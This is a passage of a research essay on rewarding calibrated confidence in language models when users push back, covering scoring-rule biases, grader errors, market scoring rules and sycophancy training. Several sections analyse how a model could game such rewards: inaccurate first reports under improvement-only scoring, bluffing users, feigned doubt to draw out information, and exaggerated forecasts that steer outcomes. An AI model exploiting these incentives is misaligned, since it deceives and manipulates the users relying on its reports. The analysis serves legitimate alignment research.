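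Larger groups have the same problem in a milder form. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division roughly replaces the weights p and 1 − p on the two outcomes with p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spread of the group's rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. If the forecasts cluster tightly around a value q, the first of Tan and colleagues' conditions implies that σ₁/σ₀ is about (1 − q)/q for any smooth proper rule. Training then pulls the forecast towards the true odds multiplied by the odds of q. If the model already forecasts the correct 70%, training pulls it towards 84%. Once it forecasts 84%, training pulls it towards 93%, and so on to the top of the scale.

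That is what Bereket and Leskovec found with a logarithmic reward. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own fixed probability, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell:

| Training algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
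| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Leaving out the division corrects the bias, and here it did not reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues also left it out, so this bias doesn't explain their results. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model to confirm it.

With more than two possible outcomes, the bias can go in other directions. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large groups, the division pulls each outcome's forecast probability towards a value proportional to the outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards when it occurs (plus a small constant). If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the forecast becomes too sharp. Otherwise it can become too flat or favour the wrong outcome.

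For example, suppose the evidence supports 57% for the Volga, 33% for the Danube and 10% for the Ural, but the model's reports are scattered around a third for each river and differ mainly in the probability they give the Volga. The Brier rewards then vary about twice as much when the Volga is right as when another river is. Dividing the rewards by these spreads shifts the training target to 40% for the Volga, 46% for the Danube and 14% for the Ural, so training would at that stage favour the Danube over the better-supported Volga. The target changes as the reports change, so these figures don't show where training would end.

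In practice, Ye and colleagues found that the division distorted forecasts only in the familiar direction, making them too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast real events from news articles, with and without the division. The division worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score, mostly by harming calibration, with little loss of resolution. The share of events for which the model favoured the right outcome hardly changed.

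The calculation above applies when all the responses in a group share the same outcome, as they do in these forecasting tasks. It doesn't directly apply when a model responds to pushback by answering the question afresh each time, because some answers in the group may be right and others wrong. But if a developer fixes the first answer and the objection, and trains only the confidence that the model states next, every response in the group concerns the same answer, so the bias should return. It would push the model's confidence towards 99% for a disputed answer with a 57% chance of being right, and towards 1% for one with a 48% chance. This is my inference from the theory. If it holds, the division would train the model to become nearly certain that its answer is right or wrong, even though the reward itself favours a moderate change in confidence.

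### When better confidence costs accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid is safe from hacking, but Qwen2.5-3B got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right after training on it, compared with 53% after training on a correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the model began overconfident. Responses with lower confidence then received higher rewards, but they were less likely to be right, so the model had fewer right answers to learn from.

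The same thing can happen under RLCR. Suppose a model has two habits. The first produces answers that are right 50% of the time, with a stated confidence of 99%, and earns an average reward of 0.01. The second produces answers that are right 35% of the time, with a stated confidence of 50%, and earns 0.10. Training will reinforce the second habit, although its answers are right less often. Combining the first habit's answers with a stated confidence of 50% would be best, earning 0.25, but training can't reinforce a combination that the model never produces.

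Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general version of this problem. If a model is overconfident on average, and its more confident responses are more often right, then the adjustment that most improves accuracy and the one that most improves calibration point in conflicting directions. They call the conflict "fundamental", which I think is too strong. Their calculation holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes, and under a safe reward the best policy is still to give the best answer with honest confidence. The two goals conflict while the model is still learning that policy, which can do damage if the training run is short.

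Their remedy is to split each response into two parts, the reasoning and answer first and the confidence second. The reward for correctness adjusts only the first part, and the reward for confidence only the second, so a wrong answer can't gain from the modest confidence that follows it. *Rewarding Doubt* also protects the answer by training only the confidence, but here the model learns to answer better at the same time. The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems, were:

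| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, model states its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Same rewards, not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues say that RLCR sacrifices accuracy. It scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 40.0% for correctness-only training, but that exam has only 30 problems, and the average difference over all five sets is 0.9 points. The gap looks larger against the 60.4% that the correctness-only model reached when it didn't have to state a confidence. The last two rows are better evidence for separating the rewards, since they differ only in whether the rewards are separated.

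The confidence reward is also flawed because, as Tan and colleagues note, it isn't proper. It is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that combines the whole group's accuracy with whether this particular answer was right. Suppose the target weights the two equally, and the model is right 70% of the time but can't tell which of its attempts are right. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, so the model minimizes the average gap by reporting 85%. Squaring the gap would make 70% the best report and would still allow separate rewards.

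Pushback could plausibly worsen the conflict, though nobody in this work tested it. After an objection, replies with lower confidence probably often concede. If the model is overconfident, a single reward for the whole reply could reinforce conceding when it was only meant to lower the stated confidence. Separate rewards should prevent that. But if the model gives the same disputed answer in every attempt, the group's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and the absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy becomes the linear score from the section on scoring rules. The model would then score best on average by reporting 100% confidence in a disputed answer with a 57% chance of being right, so I would square the gap before using this method on conversations.

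### When the grader is wrong

As in the earlier example of an unreliable grader, a model's best report is its chance of being marked right, which may differ from its chance of being right. If the grader accepts a share u of wrong answers and rejects a share v of right ones, an answer with probability p of being right gets a "correct" verdict with probability

u + (1 − u − v)p.

How far this is from p depends on the grader. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. Programs that check mathematics by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example because the model wrote "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers, with some exceptions. In one comparison on the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong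 ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to every answer, the best reports would be:

| True chance of being right | Best report, rule-based checker | Best report, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 49% |
| 57% | 51% | 62% |
| 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 95% | 85% | 81% |

The judge compresses the 0–100% scale to 34–84%, so a model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts perfectly and still be badly calibrated about the truth.

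Developers might overlook this because ordinary training copes well with random grading errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and flipped some of the grader's verdicts. With up to 20% noise, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its noise-free score, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. A model can learn which answers are better as long as right answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, but to learn calibrated confidence, it needs the rate of "correct" verdicts to match the rate of correct answers. Tan and colleagues list grading noise as a limitation of their experiments but don't measure its effect on confidence.

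Errors that depend on the wording or format of an answer are harder to deal with. A model might learn to report low confidence whenever it writes a fraction as a decimal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewrites, so the same model could learn different confidence depending on the checker's settings.

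If the developer knows the error rates, the score can be corrected. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) constructs rewards whose average over the grader's errors is a strictly proper score against the truth. Let S₁ and S₀ be the ordinary scores for a right and a wrong answer at the stated confidence. One such correction gives

- ((1 − u)S₁ − vS₀)/(1 − u − v) after a "correct" verdict
- ((1 − v)S₀ − uS₁)/(1 − u − v) after a "wrong" verdict.

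Suppose a grader mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model reports 80% confidence. The ordinary Brier reward is −0.04 if the answer is marked right and −0.64 if it is marked wrong. The corrected rewards are +0.035 and −0.715. A right answer is marked right 90% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.9 × 0.035 − 0.1 × 0.715 = −0.04, the same as the ordinary reward from a perfect grader.

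The correction makes the reward noisier. For the language-model judge above, 1 − u − v is about 0.5, so the gap between the two rewards doubles. A developer could instead adjust the reported confidence after training, but would still need the error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that adjusting confidence to match unreliable labels can make calibration against the truth worse. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a more ambitious use of the correction, which takes the noisy verdict from other forecasters' predictions and needs no answer key.

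Pushback need not affect a grader that compares the final answer with a key, but it may affect a language-model judge that reads the conversation, just as it affects the model being graded. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests a related question, whether models accept a counterargument more readily when it comes as a user's follow-up than when they see both answers at once.

A hypothetical judge normally rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, but rejects 30% of right answers when a user has disputed them. If disputed answers had a 57% chance of being right, the judge would mark them "correct" only 44% of the time, so the model would score best by reporting 44% confidence. The model would seem to overreact to users because it had learned to predict a judge that does. Correcting the figure with the judge's error rates on undisputed answers would not help, and would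 lower it slightly further, to (0.442 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 43%.

As a precaution, developers can hide the user's objection from the judge, or at least tell the judge how to treat it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, an October 2026 study of yielding under pressure, gives its judges the reference answer where one exists and instructs them that the user's repeated claim is not evidence. Developers should still measure the judge's errors separately on disputed answers, because such an instruction may not fully work.

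## How could a scoring rule be applied to a conversation with a disagreeing user?

RLCR rewards one answer to one question. In a conversation with a disagreeing user, the model answers at least twice, and the user's message in between may contain useful information. The simplest extension is to apply the same reward at every turn: one point if that turn's answer is right, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues published only the single-question version. The conversational version is derived from it, as are the worked figures below that aren't attributed to a named study.

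### Scoring confidence at every turn

By the second turn, the model has read the question, its own first answer and the user's reply. Under a proper scoring rule, it earns the highest expected reward by reporting the probability that it is right given all three. The developer doesn't have to define sycophancy or decide in advance how firm the model should be, because the average reward falls both when the model ignores the kinds of objection that are usually right and when it gives in to objections that carry no information.

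Suppose the model gives the Volga a 60% chance of being Europe's longest river, the Danube 30%, and all other rivers 10% between them. It answers "the Volga, 60%", and the user replies, "It's the Danube." How much this should matter depends on who is talking. Suppose well-informed users say "the Danube" 50% of the time when that is the right answer and 10% of the time when it isn't, while for poorly informed users the figures are 30% and 20%. To update, multiply each starting probability by the chance of hearing this message, then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

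| | Before | Well-informed user | After | Poorly informed user | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 60% | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 27% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 52% |
| Danube | 30% | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 68% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 39% |
| Other | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 5% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 9% |

If a model honestly reports confidence p in its answer, its average reward under RLCR is p². After the well-informed user's message, switching to the Danube at 68% gets an average reward of 0.46, while repeating "the Volga, 60%" gets −0.03. After the poorly informed user's message, keeping the Volga at 52% gets 0.27, while switching to the Danube at 39% gets 0.15. The Volga started out twice as likely as the Danube, so the model should switch only if users are more than twice as likely to name the Danube when the Danube is right as when it is wrong.

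The reward also favors updating on the user's message, but how strongly depends on how well informed the users are. Averaged over everything a well-informed user might say, the second turn earns 0.48 if the model updates correctly and 0.36 if it always repeats "the Volga, 60%". With poorly informed users, the figures are 0.362 and 0.360, so training with them would do almost nothing to teach a firm model the small adjustment from 60% to 52%. It would do much more to make a sycophantic model firmer, because switching to the Danube at 68% after a poorly informed user's message earns 0.07, while the correct adjustment earns 0.27.

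A single confidence figure also leaves out part of the update. The poorly informed user's disagreement raises the model's probability for the Danube from 30% to 39%, but the model can't show this while its answer is still the Volga. A developer could ask the model for a probability for each candidate, as Puri and colleagues do, and score all of them.

### What simulated users teach

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so in practice a second language model or a simple script will usually play the user. The model being trained then learns how reliable those simulated users are. If they differ from real users, it learns the wrong lesson, even with a perfect scoring rule and a perfect answer key. Here is the best response to "It's the Danube" after training with different simulated users, starting from the same 60%, 30% and 10%:

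| Simulated users | Say "Danube" when it is right | Say "Danube" when it is wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 50% | Volga, 86% |
| Right half the time, otherwise always say "Danube" | 50% | 50% | Volga, 60% |
| Right half the time, otherwise pick one of ten wrong rivers | 50% | 5% | Danube, 81% |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | Danube, 100% |

If users in the training conversations are always wrong, the model learns to treat their objections as evidence for its own answer, which is worse than learning to ignore them. When such a user says "the Danube", the answer can't be the Danube, so the model should become more confident in the Volga. Several of the pressure experiments described earlier challenged only right answers. That is a reasonable way to measure how often models give in, but the same conversations would make bad training data.

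A model that applies these lessons to different users scores poorly. One that has learned from users who are always wrong answers "the Volga, 86%" to the well-informed users above and averages −0.27. One that has learned from users who are always right answers "the Danube, 100%" to the poorly informed users and averages −0.22. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence would score zero in both cases.

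Some training methods balance right and wrong persuaders, which avoids both extremes, but the middle rows of the table show that this is not enough. Users in both rows are right half the time, but the best responses differ widely because the users make different mistakes. People who are wrong about rivers tend to name a famous long one. A script that draws its wrong answers at random will rarely name the Danube when that is the wrong answer, so the model learns to trust anyone who suggests a plausible alternative.

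A developer would therefore need to know how often real users make each kind of objection to right and to wrong answers. Huang's objection rates for chatbot users are a start, but they don't separate the kinds of objection. A user who names a river or gives a reason may know more than one who just says "no", so each kind needs its own rates. The developer could give real people questions with known answers, let them talk to the model, and fit the simulated users to what they say. The developer would have to repeat this as the model improves, because the remaining objections will concern different questions.

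### A payment for self-doubt

Suppose the users are realistic, but the reward also includes some approval for backing down. Raters may find a model more pleasant when it becomes less sure of itself after an objection. Write this as a payment of k(1 − q), which grows as the reported confidence q falls. If the answer has probability p of being right after the objection, the average of the Brier reward plus this payment is

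−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + k(1 − q).

The slope in q is −2(q − p) − k, which is zero at q = p − k/2. With p = 0.8 and k = 0.4, the best report falls from 80% to 60%. The expected score is −0.16 + 0.08 = −0.08 for a report of 80% and −0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 for a report of 60%.

This is the reverse of the bonus for sounding sure, which raised the best report by k/2. Because p already accounts for the objection, the model in effect counts it twice. In the first Volga example, the same reward would lower the report from the justified 57% to 37%.

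If k is the same in every conversation, confidence on disputed answers will be too low by k/2 at every level (until it reaches zero), so the developer can easily measure the gap and add it back. In training on human preferences, however, nobody chooses k. It depends on which responses the reward model has learned to score highly, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that reward models scored agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. The gap would then vary between conversations, so no single correction would remove it.

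Doubling the whole RLCR reward relative to the approval reward halves the shift, to 10 points in this example. Doubling only the Brier penalty would have the same effect on the report but would restore the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Another option is to use the logarithmic score, which makes the shift kq(1 − q). The approval reward would then lower an 80% report to 72% and a 99% report to 98.4%, whereas under the Brier score the 99% report would fall to 79%. The logarithmic score protects confident answers well, but its penalties are unlimited.

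Approval for adopting the user's answer has a more abrupt effect. After the poorly informed user's message, keeping the Volga earns 0.12 more than switching to the Danube, so a bonus for agreement has no effect until it exceeds 0.12, when the model starts switching every time. If the two answers were closer in score, a smaller bonus would be enough.

### Paying only for improvement

A developer might prefer to pay for what the conversation adds, by rewarding the model when its second report is better than its first. Economists have studied a scheme of this kind for *prediction markets*, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the *market scoring rule*. The market keeps one current forecast, which anyone may change. Someone who does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score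 of the forecast it replaced. Writing S for the score, r₀ for the starting forecast and r₁, r₂ and so on for the later ones, the payments add up to

[S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₂) − S(r₁)] + … + [S(r_T) − S(r_{T−1})] = S(r_T) − S(r₀).

All the intermediate forecasts cancel, so a sponsor pays no more for a thousand participants than for one if they end at the same forecast (Hanson, 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*).

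When a single model talks to a user, the cancellation is a defect. The scoring adds S(r₁) at the first turn and subtracts it at the second, so the first report has no effect on the model's total. The model could therefore report any confidence at first, and the user might act on that meaningless figure before the conversation continued. If the developer rewards only the change, S(r₂) − S(r₁), the model gains by making its first report inaccurate. A model that is 80% sure could first report 0%, with an average Brier penalty of 0.80, then report 80%, with an average penalty of 0.16, and receive an average reward of 0.64.

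Hanson's argument for honesty in the 2003 paper depends on participants being unable to change the forecast before theirs. This condition holds when someone else made the earlier forecast, but here the model made both. For honesty to be the best strategy, the trader must also ignore later rounds. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which has AI agents trade in such a market, the best move for an agent that cares only about the current round is to trade until the price equals its own belief.

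Subtracting the first score, S(r₁), has no effect on GRPO training if the first turn is already fixed. A developer could take one first answer and one objection, draw eight second replies, and reward each with S(r₂) − S(r₁). S(r₁) is the same for all eight, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the result is identical to rewarding S(r₂) alone. The difference between the two scores is more useful as a measurement after training, because it shows whether talking to users made the model's reports better or worse.

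Perhaps the user could count as a participant too. The conversation would then resemble the market in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020), where Alice makes a forecast, Bob changes it and Alice changes it again. With the model as Alice, its total payment is

[S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₃) − S(r₂)],

where r₂ is the user's forecast. The first report no longer cancels. But the model might now profit from misleading the user at first and then correcting the user's mistake.

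According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), which reworks earlier results by Chen and colleagues, whether such bluffing can improve the model's score depends on how the two sides' information is related. Bluffing does not help if their errors are independent once the true answer is given, as when the model and the user have each consulted a different unreliable atlas. Either source is useful alone, so the model does best to report what it knows immediately. Bluffing can help if the two pieces of information are independent of each other and jointly determine the answer. For example, whether a drug is safe for someone may depend on its interactions, which the model knows, and on that person's other medicines, which only the user knows. Because the value lies in combining the two, the model has a reason to hold back. That incentive is alarming in medical advice, and the developer would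 also have to turn "It's the Danube" into a probability. Awarding the full score at every turn avoids both problems.

### When a report changes what the user says next

In an endnote, Hanson's 2003 paper sets aside the possibility that a forecast influences what others report later. This possibility is hard to ignore in a chat, where the model's stated confidence may affect what the user says next. A user who might leave satisfied after reading "the Volga, 95%" may instead respond to "the Volga, 55%" by mentioning having just seen a list of rivers.

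Full scoring at every turn doesn't remove this incentive. In the three-river example, hearing out a well-informed user raised the average second-turn reward from 0.360 to 0.476, a gain of 0.116. Suppose the user says something with probability 1 − q₁, where q₁ is the model's first stated confidence, and otherwise says nothing. The first report then affects the total reward through

−(q₁ − 0.6)² + 0.116(1 − q₁),

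which has the same form as the payment for self-doubt, with k = 0.116. The best first report is 54%, although the model believes 60%. Nobody rewarded modesty, but the model gains by looking unsure because that draws out information. If users instead became more informative when they met a confident claim, the model would gain by exaggerating.

The remedy is to reward each confidence figure only with the score from its own turn, so that later turns don't affect how the first figure is trained. Ma, Wen and colleagues split a single response in a similar way. Later rewards can still reinforce the rest of the first reply, so that the model learns to ask the user useful questions.

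Influence is harder to deal with when it reaches the outcome itself. A stated confidence can change whether someone passes an exam or goes through with a job application, though not which river is longest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can affect outcomes and count one as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They prove that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the highest-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though one exists. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

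Suppose a student would have a 70% chance of passing if the model said 70%, and each extra 10 points of stated confidence raises that chance by 2 points. The honest forecast is 70%, but under the Brier score a forecast of 77% earns the highest average reward, when the student's real chance would be 71%. In such examples, the gap between forecast and truth is the strength of the influence (0.2) times the forecast's distance from 50%. Exaggerating raises the reward because it moves the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to forecast. The gain in average reward is only 0.003, so training might never produce the exaggeration.

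The effect can be large when the forecast has more influence on the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. But their formula implies that a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, −0.054, while making a run about 95% likely. The honest and much less harmful forecast of 10% would score −0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with simple linear influence, in which errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

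Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, but these rules penalize mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this. In a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits, Chan (2022) offers a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*).

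The model could also give a separate forecast for each thing the user might do, such as "80% if you revise every evening, 60% if you don't." If the forecast affects the result only through the user's choice, giving it doesn't change either of these probabilities. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that an accurate forecast then always exists, but that ordinary proper scores still generally fail to elicit it. The forecast can influence which choice the user makes, and therefore which of the two figures is scored.

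A more practical solution is to change the training procedure. Reinforcement learning with a responsive user compares rewards after each report has had its effect, so it can favour reports that manipulate the outcome. A developer could instead record what happened after the current model's reports, train the next version to predict those outcomes as if they were fixed, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this type settle on honest forecasts under suitable conditions, but these procedures don't guarantee a good outcome. In the bank example, one could settle on 90% as easily as on 10%.

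### Consistency without an answer key

Scoring every turn requires knowing the right answer. Without it, a developer can at least check whether the model's changes of mind are consistent with one another. If you can predict today that you will be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident. In Bayesian terms, your present belief has to equal the average of your possible future beliefs. This is called the *martingale property*.

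He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test. They record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, on many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. It should be zero, because the starting belief shouldn't help predict the change. A positive slope means beliefs tend to drift further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves on average 5 percentage points further up (or less far down) than one that starts at 30%.

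The experiments covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from a forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions on scientific papers. A second language model read the reasoning and assigned a number to the belief expressed at each step. When a model reasoned by itself, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting, 0.09 on papers and 0.10 on the forum debates. In forecasting, set-ups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores.

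Random errors in the starting figure would push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive results. But there may be a more mundane explanation than confirmation bias, which is that models open with cautious phrases and state their real view only at the end. In that case, the first figure understates a belief the model already held.

He and colleagues tested the models' own reasoning and left sycophancy to future work. The martingale property holds only on average over everything the user might have said, so a test of pushback has to include users who agree or say nothing. In the first section's example, the model's confidence should fall from 80% to 57% when the user objects, which happens 28% of the time, and rise to 89% otherwise, so that the average stays at 80%. If an evaluator looks only at the conversations with an objection, even a perfect reasoner fails. The same objection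 lowers weak beliefs further than strong ones. For the first section's starting beliefs of 99%, 80% and 55%, the slope of the change in confidence against starting confidence is about 0.5, five times the worst average that He and colleagues found.

Even then, a model can pass without being calibrated, as with the consistency test of Atwell and colleagues. If it never changes its confidence, every change is zero and so is the slope. A sycophantic model can also pass if it drops from 80% to 30% at every objection and rises to 99.4% whenever the user doesn't object, because its confidence still averages 80%.

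Consistency seems trainable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question many times, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning with a penalty for this drift reduced it considerably without lowering accuracy. No user was involved, so the only new information was the model's own previous answers, which shouldn't have changed its probabilities. With a real user, a penalty for predictable changes would also reward a model for never changing its probabilities. The penalty would be safest as a supplement to a proper score, on questions where the developer has answers for only some of the conversations.

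### What a reader would conclude

All of these rewards apply to a number, but users also read the words around it. A model could report a well-calibrated 57% for the Volga in a reply that begins, "You're absolutely right, and I apologise for the confusion." Alnasser and colleagues found that models often side with the user in tone while maintaining their own claim. Rewarding only the number would not train a model to make its wording match.

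Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a whole text by how well a reader can make forecasts from it. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a related question and, relying only on the paragraph, assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. If the paragraph sounds certain about something false, the reader makes a bad forecast and the model gets a lower reward, whether the certainty came from a percentage or from the phrasing.

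They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one summary, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with the reader's score. Human readers would have been too slow, so two trained networks replaced them. One picked out the candidate answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability.

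The final tests also included real people. Their forecasts were better calibrated than forecasts made after reading text from a model trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was at least comparable. The gains carried over to science questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Band and colleagues argue that a network can replace the reader because reading is not a fundamentally hard task. A simulated user who disagrees is harder to build because it has to make realistic mistakes.

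*LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, uses a simpler listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. The model being trained gives ten responses to each trivia question. The listener, a second language model, sees each response with the answer blanked out, so it has to go by how confident the response sounds. Training ranks right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects equally high, right answers that it rejects lower, and wrong answers that it accepts lowest.

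Five annotators decided whether to accept the model's answers, which they were told to treat as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. Out of just under 80 questions, training reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted from 32 to 17, and the number of right answers from 31 to 30. The test was small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

The ranking is not a proper score because it depends only on whether the listener's confidence passes one threshold, so it gives the model no reason to make 70% sound different from 95%. It also ranks an obviously unsure wrong answer as high as a confident right one, which resembles the loophole in using the Brier penalty alone. After training, the main model declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%. It seems to have used the loophole mostly where it should, because the untrained model had been much less accurate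 on those questions.

Neither project included a disagreeing user, but the reader's score could easily be extended to include one. The reader would see the whole exchange, including the objection and the model's reply, and give a probability that the Volga is right. The Brier score would then be applied to that probability. If the correct figure is 57% but the apology leaves the reader at 30%, the average penalty rises by 0.27², or 0.073. The model could avoid this by dropping the apology or by making clear that the Volga is still the more likely answer.

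When a user pushes back, the developer should score the belief of a neutral third party who reads the exchange and has no opinion of their own on the question. Band and colleagues, like Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, similarly told their readers to set aside what they already knew. The user who objected is the person the model should be informing, but their existing opinion would distort the training. Suppose the user gives the Volga only a 10% chance and ends up halfway between that and whatever the model says. To bring the user to 57%, the model would have to claim 104%, so its best available report is 100%. Scoring the belief of a user who resists would therefore train the model to exaggerate its confidence, and scoring the belief of one who gives way too easily would train it to understate its confidence.

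## What has training against pushback achieved?

Several groups have trained language models on conversations in which someone disagrees, but most rewarded the final answer and ignored the stated confidence. Their experiments still show what a model learns when training favours keeping its original answer, and whether it still accepts valid corrections.

### Training only to resist

One approach is to train the model on conversations in which a user disputes a right answer, so that it learns to keep the answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On one dataset, the rate at which the model gave in to pressure without evidence fell by 33 points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong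 answers after seeing genuine evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to do both. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. They collected several replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. They told the speaker to argue by logic, emotion or credentials, and the listener to be receptive or resistant. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it.

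They then paired replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation, and preferred the one with more points. A reply could win by keeping a right answer or by giving up a wrong one. Cases of keeping were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of case. In half of the test conversations someone argued against a right answer, and in the other half someone offered the right answer to a model that had been wrong:

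| Training | Llama 8B: right answer kept | Llama 8B: correction accepted | Llama 70B: right answer kept | Llama 70B: correction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

One-sided training overcorrects because a model can do well on it without considering the question. If every preferred reply in the data disagrees with the other speaker, the model can simply learn to always disagree. If the data also include preferred replies that agree, the model has to work out which answer is more likely to be right. The larger model didn't even keep more right answers after resist-only training, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer.

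When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. The resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but only because it had so few right answers to lose. Counting how often the model changed its answers would have missed this failure.

Balanced training did worse on some measures. After balanced training, Mistral 7B accepted slightly fewer corrections than before (59%, down from 66%) and kept fewer right answers than the version trained only to resist pushback (53% against 65%).

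Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict the balanced 8B model's choices from six features. Only two mattered: the probability the model gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to the alternative. These had equal and opposite weights, so the choice depended on the ratio of the two probabilities, much like the previous section's rule for switching from the Volga to the Danube. How sure the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. The speakers in training were always the same two small models, so the model had little opportunity to learn that some speakers deserve more weight than others.

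The reward in this method depends only on the model's answers, so it isn't a proper score. If the model keeps the Volga as its answer but lowers its confidence from 80% to 57% after an objection, its reward doesn't change.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off without any training. They either prompted models not to defer to users or altered the network's internal activity directly. The more these measures reduced adoption of the user's suggestions, the more they reduced adoption of suggestions from a reliable source, with a correlation of 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. When they removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference in open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. If deference and useful updating share parts of the network, a reward that only discourages deference is likely to reduce both.

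### Separating pressure from evidence

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to avoid the trade-off by rewarding resistance to pressure and attention to evidence separately. For each question they prepared two passages supporting opposite positions, and recorded the model's answer to each passage with no user pressure. They then added a claim of authority for one position, at three levels of strength, and trained the model with GRPO. The reward had five parts:

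- staying close to the answer given without pressure
- following the passage
- changing position when the passage supports the other side
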